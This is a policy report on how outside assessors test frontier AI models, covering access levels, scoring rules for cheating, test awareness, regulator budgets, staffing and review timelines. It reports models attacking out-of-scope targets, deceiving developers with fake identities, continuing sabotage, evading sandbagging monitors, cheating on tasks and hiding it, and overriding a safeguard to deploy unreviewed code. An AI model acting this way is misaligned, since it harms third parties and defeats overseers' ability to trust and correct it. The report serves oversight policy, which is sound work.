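| AL1 | Black-box access, including helpful-only versions and chain of thought; basic facts about training data and internal tests; a fuller account of safeguards | Mistaking refusals or active filters for inability | Raising a level after a dangerous result; keeping a slightly updated model at its old level |
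| AL2 | Everything in AL1, plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, classifier responses and detailed test methods | Missing abilities that need training to bring out; missing rare answers; misreading the developer's results | Placing a much more capable model clearly below a threshold |
| AL3 | Everything in AL2, plus activations, gradients, custom training methods, full internal reports and detailed safeguard data | Missing some hidden abilities and sandbagging; accepting a developer's incomplete summary | Close decisions near a dangerous threshold |

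AL1 access is better for raising a model's level than for ruling one out, because a dangerous result counts even if the assessor found it with a simple prompt. Ruling out a level takes more access. For example, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because the model misread scientific literature and struggled to produce new ideas. With AL2 access, an outside assessor could fine-tune the model to see whether these faults were easy to fix.

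Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 might suit cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. Deployment would usually depend on the evaluation if an external body assigned the safety level, so their reasoning could justify AL3 for almost every frontier model. That seems excessive for a minor update or a model far from any threshold. AL2 is a more sensible default, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide it today without much security risk. The assessor should still have the right to demand AL3 when it is unsure after reviewing the AL2 evidence.

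### What happens with the safeguards off

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show why an assessor needs access to the model without its safeguards. AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. With its cyber classifiers off, the model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

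Without being asked, Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. Other AI models simulated the responses, so no real system was at risk.

OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so an assessor who tested only the finished product might have learned that the safeguards worked, but not what the model would do if they failed. An assessor would need to know both to decide whether Astra was safe to release.

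Small changes to the instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 samples when AISI's instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. That is a drop from 12% to 0.4%. (These figures come from a separate account of AISI's work and aren't directly comparable with the 29.2%.)

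A test's starting point can matter just as much. In its April 2026 sabotage tests, AISI found that no model sabotaged safety research unprompted. But when AISI placed models in the middle of ongoing sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with full access, an assessor may not see how a model behaves in real use, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. At one reasoning-effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this level of test awareness and the short time available.

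Models can behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when made more aware of being evaluated, and more when made less aware.

Awareness of being tested might also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only because it had recognized that nobody would get hurt, the 29.2% figure would overstate the danger.

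A separate AISI test on the live internet suggests that assessors shouldn't rely on this explanation. AISI reported that in ten of 122 runs of a cyber challenge with several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The results show that some frontier models attack out-of-scope targets outside simulations, though not that Astra would, since it was not involved.

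More realistic tests can reduce the problem. AISI rebuilt its test environment to look more like the tools people use, and ran summaries of real tasks through it. Models could no longer reliably tell the test environment from the real one. AISI could do this because it had records of real use. An outside assessor would need the developer to supply similar records, which is another reason to ask for deployment settings.

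Reading the chain of thought helps only if the model writes down what it is thinking. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and includes less incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, Astra could evade the monitors meant to detect sandbagging. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But if models continue to reveal less in their written reasoning, AL1 will become less useful because it depends heavily on chain of thought, and fine-tuning and access to activations will matter more.

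### Three readings of one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks and estimates its 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

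Suppose a regulator had set safety levels by time horizon before the test, with Level 1 for models under 24 hours, Level 2 from 24 hours, and Level 3 from 160 hours, or four working weeks. These thresholds are illustrative, and neither METR nor OpenAI uses them.

| How cheating counts | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Level from the estimate | Level if the assessor must prove the model is above a threshold | Level if the developer must prove it is below |
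|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| As success | More than 270 hours (no interval given) | 3 | Unclear | 3 |

The fourth column uses the bottom of the confidence interval, and the fifth uses the top. The same model could get any of the three levels, depending on two choices unrelated to its abilities. The burden of proof changes the level even under METR's normal scoring rule, because 24 hours lies between 5 and 40.

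The burden of proof would not have mattered for some earlier models. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, and that whole interval would have been within Level 1. The burden of proof matters more when a model approaches a threshold or becomes too capable for the test to measure.

METR didn't consider any of its three readings robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable way to use imperfect evidence, but it means METR's conclusion depended partly on numbers from the company it was assessing.

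### Rules to settle before the test

An assessor should publish its scoring rules before testing a model. If it chose them after seeing the results, it could assign almost any level it liked, and the developer could argue for whichever rules suited it best. The assessor should keep the test questions secret, however, so that nobody can train a model on them.

The rules on elicitation should specify which version of the model the assessor will test, and with which tools, how many attempts and how much compute. AISI has found that raising the compute limit changes a model's measured capability and how fast the frontier seems to be advancing.

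Zero Energy shows how a time limit could produce the wrong level. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break in, while the older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures. Yet that model's median successful run cost $429, which a criminal group could easily afford. A better rule would base the budget on what a plausible attacker could spend, and require the assessor to report whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

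Rules on elicitation should also cover mistakes in the test. A faulty router in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and the network had no human defenders. These conditions made the attack easier, so the results don't show whether the models could break into a well-defended company. The rules could require the assessor to repeat a test whenever such a fault might affect the safety level.

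Before scoring a test, the assessor has to define cheating. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model AISI tested tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, as The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models often didn't admit it when AISI asked afterwards, so someone has to check the transcripts.

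How an assessor counts cheating should depend on the danger the test measures. In a test of whether a model can replace AI researchers, finding the answer key is not a success. But counting it as a failure may also be wrong, because the model might have solved the problem itself without it. In a cyber test, breaking into the scoring system may itself show the ability the assessor is looking for.

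The best solution is often to fix the bug, clarify the instructions and rerun the task. METR thinks prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat. The rules should therefore guarantee the assessor continued access to the same version of the model for repeat tests. If the results are still unreliable, the rules should let the assessor say so and fall back on a provisional level.

That provisional level depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer benefits from giving the assessor less access if the assessor has to prove that a model is dangerous, and more access if the developer has to prove that the model is below a threshold. Putting the burden on the developer is better for catastrophic risks, and developers already apply something like this rule to themselves. OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out Critical capability, and as a precaution,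 Anthropic treats capable models as CB-1.

Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability under every possible prompt, so a strict version of this rule would push every model to the highest level, with the extra refusals and restrictions that follow. The developer should only have to show that the model meets a stated standard, such as staying below the threshold after a set amount of fine-tuning and with a set budget.

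### What assessors have received

In 2025, most outside testers got access at roughly AL1 or less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected the terms of access for leading models, partly from the companies' own survey answers. OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 and a helpful-only version without filters. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai also reported giving helpful-only access. Google DeepMind let testers it did not name prompt Gemini 2.5 Pro with its filters off. The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba's models.

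Government testers sometimes got more access. OpenAI and Anthropic shared safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities and classifier scores with UK AISI and its American counterpart. This access is close to AL2 for safeguards.

The terms in 2026 were uneven, apart from the deeper access that METR's embedded staff received at Anthropic:

- METR did not list fine-tuning, log-probabilities or activations among the things OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that OpenAI's review of its summary did not change any conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.
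- Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. It compared Astra's test awareness with that of GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.
- UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a statement from OpenAI in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the OpenAI models in the test lacked the barriers against cyberattacks that public models have.

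The EU's Code of Practice could lead developers to give assessors more access, because its examples of adequate access include activations and gradients as well as model versions with the fewest safeguards. But these are only examples. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1, and they admit that others may interpret it differently.

### Models used only inside the company

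A model can cause harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as its public products.

An assessor would need to see results like those from OpenAI's own testing. Before releasing Astra, the company replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff to check how Astra would have handled them. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it changed a safeguard so that it could deploy code from an unreviewed branch.

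Only about 0.06% of tasks received serious flags. An outside assessor could not have run this test without OpenAI's records. The assessor would also need to know what permissions employees give the model, which actions the monitors cover, and what happened after earlier incidents. METR thinks traditional testing before release can't establish whether models are simply getting better at evading a company's monitors, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

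Outside testing also has to finish before a developer deploys a model widely inside the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had done so. xAI and Z.ai said that their outside testers finished before broad internal use, so the earlier schedule seems feasible, if their survey answers are accurate.

OpenAI has since introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, and it gave Astra a limited internal deployment before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. An assessor could require the developer to provide a model at the same two stages, first before employees can give it tools and again before access spreads across the company. The assessor would decide each time whether the model's level allowed the next step.

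## Staff, money and computing power

Testing every model twice before a company's own staff can use it freely would take more people and computing power than most assessors have. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI's budget has not changed in three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

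British figures support that ratio. DSIT, the government department that ran UK AISI until a reorganisation in summer 2026, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

| Body | Annual budget | Total staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
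| UK AISI | £60 million, about $80 million (2026/27) | No official total | More than 100 (2026) |
| CAISSI | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | No official total | No official count |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | No separate budget | More than 125 in the whole office (2025) | No official count |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | $944 million (fiscal 2024) | About 2,800 | No comparable count |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whole agency | About $7 billion (fiscal 2024) | About 19,000 | No comparable count |
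| FDA, human drug programme only | More than $2 billion (fiscal 2024) | About 6,000 | No comparable count |

The nuclear and drug figures are rounded and slightly old, and the FDA has lost staff since 2024. The gaps are far too large for this to matter. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated in July that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests the American centre employs a few dozen people.

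The gap with Britain will probably grow. HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and techUK's *Budget Bytes* confirmed that the October Budget included it. The Treasury didn't say how many years the money has to last. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year, or about $134 million. The institute also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, according to its *About* page.

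### Budgets per reactor, drug and model

The older regulators are bigger mostly because they oversee more. The NRC supervises 94 power reactors, along with research reactors, fuel plants, and hospitals and companies that use radioactive material. The FDA's drug programme decides whether to approve new drugs, reviews generic medicines and monitors drugs already on sale.

Dividing each budget by the number of things the body supervises or reviews gives a fairer comparison. For the AI bodies, that number could be the six companies that signed the White House Accord or the number of models tested. UK AISI opened in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 models by the time of DSIT's annual report (2026), which covers the period up to March 2026. That is about 12 models a year.

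| Body | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | $944 million ÷ 94 reactors | $10 million per reactor |
| FDA drug programme | $2 billion ÷ 50 new drugs approved in 2024 | $40 million per new drug |
| UK AISI | $80 million ÷ 12 models | $6.7 million per model |
| UK AISI | $80 million ÷ 6 companies | $13.3 million per company |
| CAISSI | $10 million ÷ 6 companies | $1.7 million per company |

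These figures all overstate what a single review costs, because each body does other work. UK AISI, for example, funds outside research and studies how to improve safeguards. Still, UK AISI has more money per leading developer than the NRC has per reactor, so it isn't obviously underfunded for what it does now.

If each of the six companies released four models a year, CAISI would have about $417,000 for each model, even if it did no other work. That is within the cost range Brundage and colleagues give for an AAL-1 audit, but an audit at that level is probably too weak for assigning a safety level.

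### The parts of an assessment

A cyber assessment needs engineers who can build realistic targets. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that public hacking challenges are too simple and rarely include the monitoring tools real defenders use, so the institute started building its own networks. These networks don't stay useful for long, as GPT-6.2 Astra's success against Zero Energy showed.

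For biology, an assessor needs people with laboratory experience who can tell a method that works from one that only sounds plausible. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, describes how four of the institute's experts tricked a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, using an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts. This showed that the chatbot's safeguards were weak. To find out how dangerous the model is, somebody also has to judge whether the recipe would work and whether a novice could follow it.

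Testing a model's ability to do AI research requires machine-learning engineers who could do the developer's work, because they have to write the tasks and check the transcripts for cheating. All three teams need secure rooms and computers, because their results could help an attacker.

Computing costs are the best documented. In the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, a private security firm that worked on the same study, paid nearly $100 a run for some of its hardest challenges. Each run costs little, but an assessor has to run many tasks many times to get a reliable result.

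Longer tasks also cost much more. According to the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, an AI agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At $60 for 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $1,200.

An assessor that can't afford long test runs will tend to assign models too low a level, which favours the developer even if the assessor is impartial. In the institute's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated time horizon of the most capable models from about two hours to 14. The time horizon here is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter measure than METR's 50% horizon.

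Extra computing power doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. The gains are largest on tasks where a model can check its own work by running code or trying an exploit.

### The cost of assessing 24 models a year

Suppose a public assessor had to grade 24 models a year, four from each of the six companies. Eight get a full assessment because they are either new and much more capable or close to a threshold. The other 16 are updates or smaller models and get a short assessment, which takes a quarter of the staff time and computing power.

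**Staff.** A full assessment takes 16 specialists two months, with four each for cyber, biology and chemistry, AI research, and safeguards. That is 32 person-months, and a short assessment takes eight:

(8 × 32) + (16 × 8) = 384 person-months, or 32 person-years

The assessor needs 64 specialists because they spend half their time building new tests. It also needs 32 people for security, law, management and technical support.

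**Pay.** A mid-level specialist at UK AISI earns about £110,000. Pension contributions and payroll tax bring the government's total cost to roughly $190,000, rounded up to $200,000 in the example. Support staff cost $150,000 each.

**Computing.** In a full assessment, a model tries 500 ordinary tasks ten times each at $60 a run, and 50 week-long tasks ten times each at $1,200 a run. The assessor does all of this twice, before and after fine-tuning the model:

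2 × ((500 × 10 × $60) + (50 × 10 × $1,200)) = $1.8 million

For each full assessment, 20 outside experts work for ten days at $2,000 a day each, and 100 volunteers take part in a trial at $5,000 each. Together they cost $900,000.

| Item | Arithmetic | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 64 × $200,000 | $12.8 million |
| Support staff | 32 × $150,000 | $4.8 million |
| Computing | (8 × $1.8 million) + (16 × $0.45 million) | $21.6 million |
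| Outside experts and volunteers | 8 × $0.9 million | $7.2 million |
| Secure premises and equipment | Flat amount | $10 million |
| **Total** | | **$56.4 million** |

This works out at about $2.4 million per model. Only the British salaries and the price of a run come from published figures, and the rest are guesses that someone with experience of this work could improve.

The total depends heavily on two assumptions. If week-long tasks used five billion tokens instead of one billion, computing would cost $79.2 million and the total would be $114 million. If the assessor paid its specialists $1 million each to compete with AI companies for staff, the total would be $107.6 million, even with week-long tasks at one billion tokens.

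An American bill to establish CAISI in law would give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a House hearing in July that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he had proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. On the assumptions above, $20 million would pay for about a third of the work, while $100 million would cover all of it and leave some money for higher salaries or longer runs.

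### Charging developers

Fees from AI companies, rather than taxes, could fund the body. A 2019 law requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. For work on a particular licence or inspection, the NRC charged $317 an hour in fiscal 2024. It divides its remaining costs among licence holders as annual fees, which come to more than $5 million for a power reactor.

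An AI assessor could do the same. If its specialists spent 32 person-years on assessments, at 1,500 hours a year, it could bill for 48,000 hours:

48,000 × $317 = $15.2 million

That would leave the six companies to cover $41.2 million of the $56.4 million budget, or $6.9 million each. Including the hourly charges, the average company would pay $9.4 million a year.

The FDA charges mostly by product. In fiscal 2026, a company paid $4.68 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, half as much if the application didn't need such data, and about $442,000 a year for an approved prescription drug. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the drug programme. If developers paid the full rate for the eight full assessments, half for the 16 short ones and the annual fee for all 24 models, they would pay:

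(8 × $4.68 million) + (16 × $2.34 million) + (24 × $0.442 million) = $85.5 million

Either system would raise several times CAISSI's budget from only six companies. The largest could easily afford their shares, but an equal split would be unfair to smaller ones. A $9.4 million charge is less than 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year, and almost 2% for one that earns $500 million, where the heavier duties in California and Illinois begin. Congress could avoid this by charging each company in proportion to its revenue or its spending on AI.

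The bigger risk is that the assessor would depend on so few developers for its income. In the FDA-style example, nearly 90% of the money comes from assessment fees, so the assessor would lose income whenever a developer postponed a model. It might then have to cut staff just as developers were pausing because their models had become dangerous. The FDA avoids this by raising about 80% of its drug fees from the annual charge and only 20% from applications. An AI assessor should probably also raise most of its fees from an annual charge.

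Congress would also have to give CAISSI some initial funding and let it charge fees and keep the money. CAISSI would have to hire most of its assessors before it could charge for an assessment. The FDA already had staff when it started charging for drug applications in the 1990s, because taxpayers had funded its reviews for decades.

### Recruiting from the companies

In the costed example, computing costs more than staff, but staff are harder to find. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Most federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000.

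Britain has relaxed its usual pay rules for some staff at its AI Security Institute. The institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. The top salary combines £74,605 in ordinary base pay with a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which nearly doubles it. The institute's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to base pay.

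Even £145,000 is only about $195,000. The New York Times report in The Indian Express says many of the institute's staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some called their job a "tour of duty", and Kratsios used the same phrase for what he wants in Washington.

They may give up equity as well as salary. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to nearly $900 billion in May 2026. A $100,000 stake could therefore have grown to about $22.5 million over that period, before dilution by later investors. American officials who have to sell shares can postpone the tax on their gains, but no government replaces the future gains, or the unvested shares an employee loses by leaving.

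The institute has still managed to recruit more than 100 technical staff. Some came from intelligence agencies and universities, and CEPA notes that it hired researchers away from Google DeepMind and other leading labs. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, attributes its success to early political support and freedom to operate, as well as funding and talent. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, argues in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute is a good place to work because its research turns into policy unusually directly and staff have a lot of access to senior officials.

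Security clearance also limits hiring. According to its *Careers* page, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, and not every job needs vetting. But the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain (the August advertisement asked for five), and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moved from San Francisco could start on unclassified work but might wait years to see the secret intelligence that makes government assessors valuable. The United States normally gives clearances only to citizens, which excludes many of the people who work on frontier models there.

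Keeping staff is another problem. Irving has left the institute, though he still advises it, and the *Careers* page also lists a former research director. In August the institute appointed a new director and a new chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Some turnover is normal when people join for a limited period, but each person who leaves takes knowledge of models and tests that a successor needs months to rebuild. A former employee who joins a developer also knows how the assessor tests that developer's models.

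### What private evaluators could take on

Private evaluators can pay more, but most are small. METR and Apollo Research each have a few dozen staff. METR's best-known grant was $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of donors. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations. Companies with a commercial product can raise more. For example, Irregular announced $80 million from investors in 2025. But investors expect a return, which will probably come from selling security services to frontier AI developers.

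The six METR employees working at Anthropic are a sizeable share of METR's staff, and METR has also agreed to examine a training run at OpenAI. It would struggle to supply 16 specialists for two months, eight times a year, and it doesn't specialise in biology. A government that relied on private evaluators would have to assemble a team from several of them for each full assessment, and could quickly run short of specialists if two developers finished models in the same month.

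Koivula and Tlaie describe the funding of independent assessors as brittle, because the alternative to developers' money is mostly philanthropy, which is unpredictable. A long contract from a public assessor would help. An evaluator with five years of guaranteed work could afford to train people instead of competing for the few who already have the skills.

New public bodies are making that competition harder. New York has launched an independent evaluation centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. Spread over five years, that would be $11 million a year, slightly more than CAISSI gets. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and may want to hire some of the same biologists.

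### Where more money would help

The computing shortage is the easiest one to solve with money. An assessor can buy long runs once it has the budget, and developers may supply some free. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, twice what the government is investing in it. But an assessor that decides safety levels should be careful with such gifts, because a developer could withdraw them after an unwelcome result. It would be safer to require developers by law to provide the computing, or to pay for it from fees.

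Money would also pay for secure premises and outside experts, and attract more engineers. CAISI seems to have a very good team that is too small. Transformer reports that its staff are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Yet OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. A likely reason is that UK AISI has more staff, but the developers may also have left some findings out.

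CAISSI has lacked a stable leader, and a bigger budget would not have fixed that. In April the administration fired its director, Collin Burns, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, has since resigned, and nobody has given a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Such turnover may deter senior researchers who have other offers, whatever the office pays. Britain has had a milder version of the problem. When the government abolished DSIT, Lord Tarassenko warned that a reorganisation would take 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly.

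More money also can't quickly increase the number of people who understand both dangerous biology and frontier models and can get a security clearance. If every assessor raises salaries at once, they will mostly hire these people from each other. Governments could instead pay biologists to learn to test models, and start the clearance process before the biologists are needed. A new recruit might be useful within a year or two, so an assessor that has to grade models in 2028 should be hiring trainees now.

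## Whether assessment can keep pace with releases

Trained staff can't do much if a model reaches them a few days before its release, and developers release models quickly. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, changed leader 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader held its place for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for 100 days.

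Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro after seven weeks, but the confidence intervals of their scores overlap. Several leads would have lasted moderately longer if Epoch counted only clear improvements.

The assessor's workload depends more on how many models are released than on which one leads the index. Epoch lists five Anthropic models released between 5 February and 9 June 2026, not counting Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. The costed example above budgeted for four releases per company per year. One of the five, Claude Fable 5, never led the index because GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly higher, but it was the model that Commerce's export order took offline.

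Releases also cluster. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The assessor in the costed example has only enough specialists to finish one full assessment in a month.

### How long outsiders get

Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers usually get much less time. miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the periods that developers and testers have disclosed. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table adds Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra to this list.

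| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

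Many developers do not disclose testing times, so the known cases may not be typical. In 2025, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest access it had given an outside tester was three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks. Neither company named the testers, which makes the claims hard to check.

A short testing window can leave a tester with nothing to report. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release and a second version two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long, an option that a body required to assign a level wouldn't have.

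Developers often have a model for much longer than their testers do. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal alignment review, and released the model to partners 42 days (about 30 business days) later, on 7 April. An outside assessor that started when the staff did could have had the EU's 20 days without delaying the release.

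### What fits into 30 days

Both the June executive order and Gottheimer's bill allow 30 days for a government review, which is about 21 business days.

| Test | Time it takes | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Hours or days | Yes, with repeats |
| Long cyber tasks | Up to several days a run, with many runs at once | Yes |
| Expert probing of the model and its safeguards | One to three weeks | Yes, if it starts early |
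| Retesting after the developer fixes a weakness | Days | Only if the assessor keeps time free for it |
| Designing a test for an unfamiliar ability | Often more than three weeks | Rarely |
| A laboratory trial with novices | Months | No |

A review can easily end before the evaluator has retested the safeguards that a developer fixed. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for many different requests, in only six hours. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't verify the final version of the safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A 30-day review should therefore set aside perhaps the last week for checking fixes.

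Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. An assessor with 30 days would mostly have to use tests it had built before the model arrived.

### A trial that took eight months

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns whether a model helps people with basic training to make a weapon, and a laboratory trial comes closest to testing this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly split 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble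 the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A model might therefore have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate.

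So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026. The lead on Epoch's index changed at least five times in between. Participants got GPT-5 only for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five, so the results describe a mixture of models, all out of date by publication. An assessor could use its results before publishing them, but the sessions alone took eight weeks.

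Trials that test only whether people can plan an experiment are quicker, and Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview included one on virology protocols. For laboratory work, an assessor could run a trial once or twice a year with the best models available, then use quick tests to check whether each new model was much more capable than the ones in the last trial. This assumes that quick tests predict how much a model helps people in practice. Hong and colleagues give reason to doubt that. Models do very well on biology benchmarks, yet both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

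### Review clocks for drugs and reactors

Older regulators take much longer than 30 days. The FDA aims to decide on most applications for entirely new drugs within about 12 months of submission, or eight for priority drugs, including 60 days to check that the application is complete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about six years to certify NuScale's small reactor design, from the application at the end of 2016 to January 2023. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

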